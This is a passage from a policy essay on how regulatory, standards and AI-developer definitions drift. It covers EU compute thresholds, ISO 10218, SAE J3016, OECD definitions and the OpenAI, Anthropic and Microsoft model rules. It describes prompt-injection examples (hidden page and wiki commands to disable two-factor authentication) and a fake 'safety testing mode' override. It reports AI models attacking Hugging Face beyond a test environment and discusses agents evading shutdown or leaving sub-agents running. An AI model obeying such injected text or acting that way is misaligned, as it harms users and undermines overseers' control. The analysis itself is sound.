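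The EU's training-compute threshold creates only a presumption. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" poses "systemic risk", which gives its provider extra duties (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model does not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

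By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

### The arithmetic of decay

A compute threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer remarkable. Training methods also improve, so developers need fewer operations to reach a given level of capability and can eventually reach it without crossing the threshold. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes that any such rule will soon be both overinclusive and underinclusive.

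The second effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a capability takes C0 operations to train today, and that better methods divide the requirement by f each year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C0 / f^t

If f is 3, a developer could match a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today with 10^25 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^24, in two years, and the new model would escape the EU's presumption. If a capability requires C0 operations today, and C0 is above a threshold T, the requirement will fall below T after ln(C0/T) / ln(f) years. At the same rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations today, ten times the EU's threshold, while staying below that threshold in about 2.1 years.

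| Yearly fall in operations needed | Needed after two years, starting from 10^25 | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

The rate of improvement is uncertain. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that the cost of training a rudimentary program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of 200. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two years, as the article assumes, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of four. Better methods would then account for the remaining factor of 50, or about 2.7 a year. This estimate comes from one simple task several years ago, and today's language models may be improving at quite a different rate.

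To hold the threshold at a fixed level of capability, the Commission would have to divide it by f every year. The complaint that tens of models will soon exceed the threshold is an argument for raising it instead. Which is right depends on the Act's purpose. If the Act is meant to address a particular danger, such as a model that can help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because the danger doesn't shrink when more companies can build such a model. If it is meant to cover the most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, the threshold should rise. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the second purpose better, since it describes them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under that definition, an unchanged model can lose its high-impact capabilities when its competitors improve.

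Regulators faced the same choice with supercomputers and only ever raised the limit, which suited the companies that sold computers. Raising the threshold may also be the easier choice with AI, because the companies that want it raised know what they would save.

### Small models and long answers

The formula assumes that a developer trains each model from scratch. In distillation, a developer instead trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. The small model can pick up much of the large one's ability with far fewer operations, so its own training count is a poor measure of what it can do. The EU's guidelines deal with part of this problem. According to Technology's Legal Edge, they still count smaller, more efficient variants as general-purpose models if the larger models they came from met the test. But that does not mean the variants are presumed to pose a systemic risk.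 A regulator may also find it hard to trace a model's origins if one company has distilled another's model.

Heavy computing at the time of use also weakens the link. A developer can let a model work on a problem for longer, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. Article 51 counts only the computation used to train a model, so the count is the same whether a user spends a cent or a thousand dollars on an answer. The count also doesn't depend on how many copies are running. A training threshold would have classified the models that attacked Hugging Face the same way if there had been one agent instead of 700.

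Wang and colleagues argue that such changes are already making compute thresholds ineffective. They point to systems that match the state of the art with much less computing, citing coverage of the Chinese company DeepSeek among other sources, and to large gains from simple changes in how developers adapt a finished model. They make the point in passing and do not measure how much the link between compute and capability has weakened. Training compute could become a poor guide to which models are dangerous even if it remains a good guide to which company has the strongest model.

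### A first filter

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. A developer can estimate training compute in advance, so a regulator can step in before a dangerous model exists. An auditor can check the figure against hardware records, which is much easier than judging whether a model is "highly capable". The threshold also exempts the great majority of developers, whose models are far below it. Defenders can treat it as a first filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, without claiming that it measures danger.

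Wang and colleagues accept some of this, but think that regulators should use technical proxies sparingly. They would rather regulate what people do with AI and the harm that results, and would allow a technical threshold only when three conditions hold:

- rules that don't depend on the technology are demonstrably impractical
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology
- the benefits of the threshold outweigh its harms

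The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues say that catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics, may need rules of this kind because it would be too late to act after the harm. They also warn that a compute threshold could cover harmless work such as climate modelling, but this objection seems weak against the EU's threshold, which applies only to general-purpose models.

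The filter's more serious weakness is that missed dangerous models are less likely to be corrected than harmless models caught by mistake. A company has every reason to contest the presumption if its harmless model is above the threshold, but no reason to volunteer a dangerous model that is below it. The Commission has to find that model itself or wait for an alert from its panel of scientific experts. As training methods improve, missed dangerous models will make up more of the filter's errors.

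Supporters of MTOPS also argued that an imperfect benchmark was better than none, and it remained in force for five years after the Pentagon had called it ineffective. The EU is better placed than the US was because the Commission can change its threshold and can designate a model without relying on it. The EU could also rely more on tests of what models can do, as some AI companies do in their safety policies. But Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks for general-purpose models often look little like the work people use the models for, and that results can vary a great deal with how a developer has adapted the model. Regulators would probably also find it easier to agree on how many operations were used to train a model than on which tests for dangerous abilities to run.

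## How do standards bodies keep their definitions current?

US officials left the 500 MTOPS exemption in their export rules long after it had become useless. Organisations that write technical standards try to prevent such lapses by setting a deadline for a committee to review each document. A technical standard is an agreed description of how to build, test or talk about something. Standards are voluntary, but a law or contract can make one binding by citing it, so a committee of engineers may decide what a legal term covers.

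### Confirm, revise or withdraw

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies. It shares its procedures with its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under the latest edition of those procedures, ISO/IEC (2026), a new standard goes through four main steps.

1. A national body, or another organisation with the right to do so, proposes the work. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must approve, and at least four or five must promise experts.
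2. A working group of those experts writes a draft and reworks it until they reach a consensus.
3. National bodies vote on the draft for 12 weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. National bodies vote for another six weeks on a final draft. Nobody may make technical changes at this point, so any comments wait until the next review.

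A vote against a draft counts only if it comes with technical comments. If a project has not reached the last step within 36 months, ISO or the IEC cancels it automatically, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. A committee can decide on its own to revise an existing standard, and then follows the same procedure from the second step. A new definition can therefore take three or four years after everyone has agreed that the old one needs revision.

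At a review, the committee can confirm a standard that is still valid and needs no change, revise or amend one that is still useful but needs technical changes, or withdraw one that is no longer valid. Guidance from ISO (2019) called for a review at least every five years. According to a circular from ISO (2026), "stability dates" will replace that system from May 2027. A stability date is the year until which a committee expects a standard to stay unchanged. For a first edition, it can be at most five years away, but each confirmation can then add up to 12 years, and a committee can confirm a standard any number of times.

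A committee could therefore confirm a standard when it was five years old and not have to review it again until it was 17. Committees may choose earlier dates or start a revision at any time, and ISO tells them they will need to monitor their standards more actively. But reviews are required only on a schedule, so a jump in AI capabilities a month after a confirmation would not require a new review.

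ISO and the IEC also have two quicker procedures, but neither can correct drift. Committees can issue corrections, but only to fix mistakes or ambiguities they introduced by accident, not to update outdated information. They can also answer urgent questions from users within four weeks, as long as the answer does not change any of the standard's provisions. This restriction is close to the one Lord Leggatt set for judges.

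### From collaborative robots to collaborative applications

ISO overhauled its safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2011 and next in 2025. Between those editions, "collaborative robot", or "cobot", became the usual name for a robotic arm or machine that could work alongside people, according to Manufacturing Dive. The committee stopped using the terms "collaborative robot" and "collaborative operation" in the new edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), because "only the application can be developed, verified and validated as a collaborative application".

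An application includes more than the robot. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition dealt with a robot and the tool on the end of its arm, and readers had to infer that it also covered the parts the robot handled, its intended use and its safeguards. The 2025 edition covers these explicitly. IDEC, which sells automation equipment, quotes the new definition of a collaborative application as one "that contains one or more collaborative tasks".

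The old term "cobot" was a proxy for "safe to work beside", but it could cover dangerous robots and exclude safe ones. An arm that limits its own force may be harmless when it hands someone a sponge but dangerous when it holds a blade. A heavy robot with no such limit can share a space with people if sensors slow or stop it as they approach. ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* reports that the ISO working group advises people to avoid the word "cobot" because any robot can work in a collaborative application with the right external equipment.

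The 2011 standard did not fit how robots were used for most of a decade or longer. ISO knew by 2016 that it was not enough, because robots had begun to work directly with people and ISO published a separate specification for collaborative applications that year. It moved that material into the main standard in 2025. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) reports that the revision took nearly eight years, about twice the longest period that ISO now allows.

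The committee may have taken so long to change the terms partly because it was rewriting so much else. IDEC says that the second part of the standard is three times as long as before, and that its terms and definitions grew from two pages to 15. Machine Design reports that the number of required safety functions rose from a few to more than 20. ISO's rules let a committee amend one part of a standard without opening the rest to comment. That might be a better way to fix a single bad term, although an amendment needs the same votes as a full revision.

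The committee announced in the introduction to the new edition that it had dropped the terms, but this change is not in the foreword's list of main changes. A factory manager who read only that list could go on buying "collaborative robots" without learning that the term was no longer in the standard.

The new terms reached different countries at different speeds. van der Hoeven (2025), in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, reports that the US adapted its national standard from the ISO text within the year. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. When ELE Times described the third edition, ISO had already cancelled the 2011 edition, but the EU had not yet listed the new one, so manufacturers that switched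 to it could not yet rely on it for the presumption.

### "Autonomous" cars

Engineers who grade driving automation use J3016, a document from the professional association SAE International. It sorts automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a typically skilled person can). The first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined in detail only the top three levels, at which the system does all of the driving while it is engaged. The second edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), covered the full range, including systems that share the driving with a person.

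SAE International published further editions of J3016 in 2018 and 2021. In SAE Update (2022), a speaker named Nicols called this "fairly rapid" for a standard, and it is quicker than the 14 years between editions of the robot standard. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) describes how J3016 began as a common technical vocabulary and expanded to include the human roles in automated driving.

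The first edition of SAE International's driving automation taxonomy, published in 2014, used "driving mode" for the conditions in which a system is designed to drive. But the term left out many of the relevant conditions. A system may be limited to a few city streets, for example. By the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, the committee had replaced "driving mode" with "operational design domain".

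The committee's best-known advice is to avoid the word "autonomous", for which it gives several reasons:

- Researchers in robotics first used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently. People then casually widened it to mean "automated", which is usage drift.
- The wider sense hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. The committee would call a vehicle that does "cooperative".
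- Some people use the word only for Level 5 and others for every level, while some US states have defined it in law to mean roughly Level 3 and above.
- In law, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

New technology did not force this change. Nicols says that "autonomous" was the wrong word "right from day one", and blames the public's casual use of it. A standards body can't make legislators adopt its vocabulary, and the advice has had limited effect outside engineering. In 2021 the committee also recommended against "self-driving" and "automated vehicle", but three years later the UK Parliament used both terms in its Automated Vehicles Act.

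The objection to "automated vehicle" resembles ISO's objection to "collaborative robot", because both committees had found that engineers were treating a property of a machine's use as a property of the machine. One car may have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and a Level 4 parking feature, so the level applies to whichever feature is engaged at the time, not to the car as a whole.

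Under J3016, a manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International acknowledges that no set of tests can conclusively verify the level. A company may not relabel a Level 4 feature as Level 2 just because a test driver is supervising a prototype. But the standard still relies on the company to be honest about its intentions, as the Pentagon's definition of semi-autonomous weapons relies on the armed forces. SAE International stresses that J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements. The weakness matters more to lawmakers than to engineers, because if a legislature attaches duties to the levels, a manufacturer's description of its own product will help decide which duties apply.

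### What is an "AI system"?

The most influential definitions of AI come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) trace the terms "AI system" and "AI model" through more than 80 official documents and a search of academic papers. They find that most legal and technical definitions derive from the OECD's work, which borrowed from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

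The OECD defined an AI system in 2019, revised the definition in November 2023, and in 2024 published a memorandum explaining the revision. The final text of the EU's AI Act closely follows the revised definition and shows what changed.

| | OECD, 2019 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "A given set of Objectives" | "Explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Outputs | "Recommendations, predictions or decisions" | "Predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
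| How it works | Perceives its environment, builds models of it and uses them to form options | Infers from its input how to produce outputs |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

The OECD revised its definition of an AI system just under a year after ChatGPT was released in 2022. Garcia and Tursman, in a handbook of legal definitions from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, connect the new wording to that release. The old definition covered systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. A poem is not obviously any of these, so a system that wrote poems might have fallen outside it, and adding "content" removed the doubt. The new wording also includes "implicit" objectives, to cover systems that nobody has given a stated goal. The OECD could act faster than ISO partly because its definition is not binding, which makes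 it easier for governments to agree to.

The European Commission adapted the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system for its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. The OECD then revised its definition, partly to support alignment with the EU's plans, and the EU brought its final text closer to the revised version. US states also borrowed the revised definition, including Colorado for its AI law.

Some definitions did not need an update. Garcia and Tursman point to the proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act, which covers any "automated decision system" regardless of the technology it uses. Its definition still worked unchanged after ChatGPT's release, but this was because it covers fewer uses. A program that only writes poems, for example, would presumably still fall outside it.

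### The assumptions that disappeared

Sun and colleagues argue that the meanings of both terms have followed changes in technology rather than any deliberate effort to refine them. Their history shows several assumptions dropping out of the definitions:

- A model does one job. A 2016 definition treated machine learning models as statistical approximations that work correctly only "a certain portion of the time". By 2021 researchers were defining "foundation models" by the wide variety of tasks to which people could adapt them.
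- Developers choose what a system can do. By 2022 definitions were mentioning "unintended purposes" and tasks for which nobody had specifically trained the system.
- A system stays as its makers built it. The AI Act allows for systems that change while in use.
- A model describes the world, and something else decides what to do.

The last change is the most important for rules that treat models and systems differently. In Russell and Norvig's textbook, a model is the part of a program that keeps track of "how the world works". It might predict that food will decay in a closed fridge, but it doesn't decide whether to throw the food away. The OECD's 2019 definition kept this sense by calling a model an "actionable representation" of a system's environment. A separate part, the "operational logic", turned inputs into recommendations or decisions.

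In 2022 the OECD kept the old description of a model but replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in its diagram of an AI system. By 2024 it defined a model as "a core component of an AI system used to make inferences". The term had previously meant something a decision-maker consults, but it now covered something that can make the decision. The new definition fits large language models, which carry out tasks themselves and don't obviously represent anything except, perhaps, the text they learned from.

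Sun and colleagues count five definitions of "AI model" in the OECD's 2024 explanation and consider them contradictory. Some conflict less than that suggests, because a neural network can be a component of a system, a function from inputs to outputs and a representation of its training data at once. Their timeline also rests on few academic sources, since only 37 of the 896 papers they screened met their criteria, but the change in the OECD's own wording is clear.

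A loose boundary between models and systems did little harm in a document that, as the OECD put it, "intentionally does not address" liability. It matters more in the AI Act, which gives model providers and system providers different duties but defines a "general-purpose AI model" without defining an AI model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the underlying model. It let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the disclosures did not change the model, which may still have contained the data. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface.

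That proposal is precise, but it describes today's neural networks. The OECD's 2024 text likewise says that a model's parameters "usually remain fixed after deployment". If developers start selling models that keep learning from their users, a regulator may struggle to tell whether the model people are using in June is the one it assessed in January.

### Which edition does a law mean?

A rule can cite a standard with a dated or an undated reference. A dated reference names an edition, such as "ISO 10218-1:2011", and the rule keeps that edition's definitions even after the standards body cancels it. An undated reference gives only the number, "ISO 10218-1", and normally means the latest edition, so the rule's terms change meaning when a new edition redefines them.

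Suppose that in 2020 a factory signed a long-term contract for "collaborative robots that comply with ISO 10218". If the contract refers to the latest edition, since 2025 the supplier has had to meet a standard under which no robot is collaborative, so the revision has caused a presupposition failure. If the contract refers to the 2011 edition, "collaborative robot" keeps its old meaning, but the supplier doesn't have to meet newer requirements, such as those on cybersecurity.

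Standards also cite each other. SAE International's J3016 excludes active safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, from its levels, so a carmaker doesn't have to call a car automated just because it can brake by itself. Nevada made the mistake of treating such cars as automated in 2011. J3016 reprints its definition of "active safety system" from another SAE publication, J3063. But SAE also tells readers of J3016 to use the latest issue of its other publications unless J3016 indicates otherwise. If the definition in J3063 changed, readers would find the old meaning in J3016 and a different one in the latest J3063.

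Another problem with an undated reference in a law is that it lets an unelected committee change what the law requires. European standards bodies already follow ISO's decisions closely. According to its *Review of European Standards*, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) does not separately review a European standard that is identical to an ISO one, and treats it as confirmed whenever ISO confirms the original. Under the EU's official list, a public authority decides when a new edition gives manufacturers a legal presumption, but this led to the delay that robot makers experienced.

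The AI Act takes a third approach by copying the OECD's wording without citing it. This has the same effect as a dated reference, except that the definition doesn't include its source. If the OECD changes its definition again, the Act will keep its present wording until EU legislators amend it, and the two texts they worked to align will diverge.

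## How have developers' rules for AI models kept up with what the models can do?

AI developers can rewrite their own rules much faster than a standards body can, because they don't need anyone else's vote. OpenAI released the first draft of its Model Spec, the rules it wants its models to follow, in May 2024, and had published at least six more versions by the end of October 2026. In that time, its models went from mostly answering questions to working on their own for hours, using other software. Some of the Spec's terms came to cover the new behaviour, and OpenAI replaced others.

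For two years, OpenAI used the word "assistant" for a widening range of systems. Its *Model Spec* (2024) defined the assistant as "the entity that the end user or developer interacts with". This suits a chatbot, which does nothing until somebody types, but an agent may work all night without interacting with anyone. The October 2025 version kept the definition and added a note that people sometimes say "agent" for more autonomous deployments (OpenAI, 2025). According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, the version of 29 October 2026 instead calls the model "GPT" to reflect "its broader range of uses". Because a name doesn't describe a job, it can't go out of date in the same way, but it also loses the suggestion that the model is there to help somebody.

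The meaning of "agent" had changed too. In the 2024 draft's examples, a developer tells the model that it is "an agent for Acme store", meaning a sales representative. By late 2025, OpenAI was also using the word for a program that acts by itself.

### Who may give instructions

The Spec ranks the people who can instruct a model in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. A "developer" here is a customer who builds software on OpenAI's models, and a "user" is whoever uses that software. If a shop builds a customer-service chatbot, the shop is the developer and the shopper is the user. If the shop tells the model to steer conversations towards its own products and the shopper asks for a competitor's, the model follows the shop's instruction.

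| | May 2024 | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of authority | Platform, developer, user, tool | Platform, developer, user, guideline | Root, system, developer, user, guideline |
| Text that comes from a tool | Information only, unless an instruction explicitly overrides this | No authority, unless an instruction explicitly delegates it | No authority, unless an instruction delegates it, sometimes implicitly |
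| Limits on action | Help "without overstepping" | No goals beyond those "directly stated or implied" | An agreed scope with a shutdown timer |
| If the task is unclear | Ask in a live chat, otherwise proceed | Guess safely or ask, as appropriate | The same, but an agent should also avoid irreversible costs |

A "guideline" is a default that the model may drop if the context suggests it should. For example, a model that avoids swearing by default may swear when a user wants a realistic pirate character.

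OpenAI has changed what it means by a "system" message. In 2024, it noted that "developer" messages had formerly been called "system" messages. By February 2025, it was using "system" again, but for messages that OpenAI adds to a conversation. An engineer who learned the early labels and had not followed the changes could easily mistake OpenAI's instructions for a customer's.

The top level of authority needed a more serious repair. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave its strictest rules and its own system messages the same "platform" authority. That version also let a later message replace an earlier instruction at the same level, so a literal reader could conclude that a system message could switch off a safety rule. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz observed that whoever is at platform level can change the other rules. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level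 "root" and placed it above system messages (*Model Release Notes*). In a later example, a system message announces a "safety testing mode" with no safety policies, and the model still refuses a prohibited request.

The terms "user" and "developer" don't always refer to a human. OpenAI puts end users' messages in the user's part of a conversation, but also uses that part as "a catch-all" for other data. It acknowledges that a model running inside a customer's software can't determine whether there is an end user apart from the developer. When a supervising agent sends a task to a subordinate one, the task's authority therefore depends on where a programmer chose to put the text. It has a user's authority if it arrives as a user's message, but none if it arrives as the output of a tool.

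Anthropic's rules for its model Claude, which it calls a constitution, use "operator" to mean the company or person that builds a product on the model, roughly what OpenAI calls a developer. In the Pentagon's directive, an operator is a person who operates a weapon. Anthropic's operator usually writes its instructions in advance and isn't there when the model follows them. If the imaginary army read "an operator must approve each target" in Anthropic's sense, standing instructions that a contractor wrote months earlier might count as approval.

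### When a web page counts as an instruction

Since the first draft of its Model Spec, OpenAI has wanted its models to treat text from tools as information, not instructions. The danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in material the model will read. In OpenAI's example, a web page contains an instruction for any visiting language model to add a certain link to its reply. The model should read the page but leave the link out.

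This rule is good for a chatbot that fetches a page to answer a question, but awkward for an agent that works mostly with other people's files. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a shared software project, and the project includes a file of formatting rules for contributors. The user would want the agent to follow those rules but never said so.

In October 2025, OpenAI dealt with such cases partly by deleting the word "explicitly" from its rule on tool outputs. The February version had told models to ignore commands in tool outputs unless a higher instruction "explicitly delegates authority" to them. According to the October release notes, models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having "implicit authority", if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The same formatting file could now count as an instruction, and the model has to judge whether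 it does.

In another of OpenAI's examples, a user explicitly tells the model to follow the security procedures on the company's wiki, but an attacker has added directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. Although the user delegated authority to the page, OpenAI wants the model to stop and check, because an IT department would not normally ask for such things. An attacker who asked for something an IT department might plausibly want would be harder to catch.

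The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A remark the user made weeks ago could then affect how broadly the model interprets today's request.

### How much a task permits

The first draft of OpenAI's rules included little about overstepping because chatbots mainly overstepped by writing too much or changing text nobody had asked them to change. By February 2025, OpenAI was warning against unrequested action. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to say but must never message the colleague itself.

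That version forbade a model to pursue goals in ways that the instructions had not "directly stated or implied". By October the phrase had become the much narrower "directly stated or logically dictated". A request to organise a party implies that somebody should invite the guests but doesn't logically dictate it. The release notes for September and October don't mention this edit. They describe a new principle, that an agent may act only with the user's "explicit or implicit agreement", which, unlike the edit, seems to accept implied permission.

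In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents. One is that an agent and its user should share a "scope of autonomy" that defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop for approval. The product's design can set this scope, or the agent and user can negotiate it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book a business trip to London. The model first proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, and checks a few assumptions about flights and hotels. It must then keep to the agreed scope, even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest.

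Every scope needs a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until somebody confirms a new scope. Activities such as hacking, deception, acquiring resources and starting sub-agents need explicit authorisation from an applicable instruction. Any sub-agents must keep to the same scope and obey any request to stop. OpenAI also warned that constant requests for trivial approvals could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", the same problem as with the army's approve key.

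The second principle, on side effects, favours actions that are easy to reverse. Agents should also behave as though their actions have real consequences, even when they are probably in a test, unless explicitly told otherwise. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like a clear breach of that wording. OpenAI had presumably authorised hacking for its cybersecurity evaluation, but only inside the test environment. However, the Spec describes the intended behaviour of "the models that power OpenAI's products", and the main attacker was an unreleased internal model, so the Spec has much the same gap as the EU's AI Act.

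The objective "benefit humanity" became more dangerous as models gained the power to act. The 2024 draft of OpenAI's Model Spec listed it among the assistant's own objectives. In a chatbot, it could do little more than affect the answers. An agent with an email account might take it as a reason to report its user to the police or give away the company's money. By February 2025, OpenAI wanted models to consider its mission when interpreting the Spec, but not to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructed them to. In September it added a section called "No other objectives", which rules out whistleblowing, evading shutdown and gathering computing power, among other things.

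### "Ask if unsure", at two in the morning

The 2024 draft contains a rule headed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". The rule is sensible advice for a chat, but it can require something quite different of an agent.

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to remove duplicate entries from the customer database, then goes home. At two in the morning, the agent finds 3,000 pairs of entries that share a surname and an address, including some that are duplicates and some that belong to married couples.

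In the 2024 draft, what the agent should do depends on a setting called "interactive". The setting is on by default, which means the agent should ask, and the manager comes in to find a question on the screen and no work done since two o'clock. If a developer has turned the setting off, the model should proceed "even if there is some ambiguity in the query", and the agent deletes the records of thousands of real customers.

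The drafters' example of a non-interactive task was translating a short piece of code into another programming language, where a wrong guess wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time. The setting recorded whether a person was reading along. It was also a reasonable proxy for low stakes at the time, because a model whose output went straight to another program was mostly producing text. Once a model can delete records, a wrong guess is more dangerous when no one is reading along.

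The February 2025 version lets the model make "a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. The agent can't safely guess which couples are duplicates, and stating its assumptions helps little if the manager reads them after the deletion.

Under the October 2025 version, the agent should do roughly the following.

1. Before the manager leaves, it asks what counts as a duplicate and agrees on what it may delete and when it must stop.
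2. Overnight it backs up the database, merges the obvious duplicates and sets the doubtful pairs aside.
3. If the timer runs out, it stops, finished or not.
4. In the morning it reports what it did and how to undo it, and asks about the remaining pairs.

Agents are now expected to ask most of their questions before starting work, and to avoid permanent damage when nobody is available to answer. This is a much better rule for agents, but it depends on the agent predicting before it starts what it will be unsure about hours later. Like every version of the rule, it also depends on the agent noticing that it is unsure. For example, an agent removing duplicate records might never consider that two similar records could belong to a married couple. It would then delete one without breaking the rule as it understands it.

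It is also unclear whom the agent has to ask. If a supervising agent gave the order and its messages arrive as user messages, the subordinate agent can "ask the user" and get an answer in a second without consulting a person. OpenAI partly prevented this by requiring the "original user or developer" to approve any change of scope. That helps if a person started the chain of agents and each agent passes the question back.

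### Microsoft's draft and the right to stop a model

Microsoft started later and gave shutdown a prominent place in its rules. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft is 37 pages long and should guide model development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft has asked for comments (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026), so the wording may change.

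Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, added that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, as The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

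The meaning of "shutdown" may be the next to broaden. Shutting down a chatbot means closing a window or switching off a server. An agent that is shut down may leave behind other agents it started, a job scheduled for the next morning or a half-finished transfer between two bank accounts. A model could stop at once, as the rule requires, while the work it started continues. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, which addresses some of this, stop requests also apply to sub-agents, and agents should plan for an abrupt halt partway through an irreversible action.

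The duty to fail rather than evade the rules has a different weakness, because it depends on the model recognizing when a rule applies. A model that does can comply by giving up, but one that reads the rule too narrowly will carry on, and under that reading it has not evaded the rule. The aim of keeping people in "meaningful" control, as Revell's article describes it, will not go out of date quickly, but people will disagree about what it requires, which is also the difficulty with the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want for weapons.

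### What prompts a revision

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes how the company updates its rules for model behaviour. Any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from research, product, legal and other teams approves the final text. The company lists four things that usually prompt an update: public feedback, problems it finds internally, changes in its wider policies, and new capabilities or products, which it says led to the rules on autonomous agents. It tries to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do.

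That horizon is short compared with ISO's, and it has allowed OpenAI to remove rules as well as add them. In earlier versions, OpenAI told models to show their working before answering hard calculations. Models later learned to do this in training, and in August 2026 OpenAI deleted its "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models". Few of the laws and standards described so far lost a clause so soon after it became unnecessary.

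The company also argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". Publishing the rules does at least make edits visible. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) said the company would stop writing a blog post for every update but would keep publishing new versions, so outsiders can compare them. Comparing versions does not reveal reference drift, because the wording stays the same. Between May 2024 and the next version, the sentence about proceeding despite ambiguity did not change, yet it would have covered any agent that a developer ran with the interactive setting off.

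OpenAI's models also follow something like a dated reference. The Spec directs each model to obey the version it was trained on and ignore "any previous, later, or alternative versions". This prevents a user from loosening a model's rules by pasting in a more permissive edition. As a result, two models on sale at the same time may follow different rules. A correction reaches customers only when OpenAI trains or retrains a model on it. The newest text on the website describes what the company intends, but a customer's older model may have learned something different.

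### Specific rules or explained reasons

Anthropic changed the form of its rules more than OpenAI did. Its 2023 constitution was a list of short principles, some of them adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, a model compared two possible replies and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The list was designed for choosing between pieces of text, so it gave little guidance to an agent deciding whether to delete a file. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is a long document written mainly for Claude to read. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains what Anthropic wants and why.

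Anthropic gives two main reasons for this. The first is that rules can't anticipate every situation, and they do harm when a model follows them rigidly where they don't serve their purpose. The second is that training on a narrow rule may teach a model a broader lesson than intended. For example, a model that learns to always recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional subject, even when that doesn't help, may come to put protecting itself above the user's needs.

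In its March 2026 account, OpenAI gave other reasons for specific rules. People outside the company can use them to tell whether a model's behavior is a fault or a deliberate choice, and employees can use them to settle arguments and design tests. Rules also help because a model sees only its own conversation and may not know what a user plans to do with an answer or what other safeguards exist. OpenAI accepts that some rules only make up for models' limited intelligence and are becoming less necessary, but it doesn't think greater intelligence will settle disagreements about values. Even if a model could work out every consequence of an answer, somebody would still have to decide which consequences matter more.

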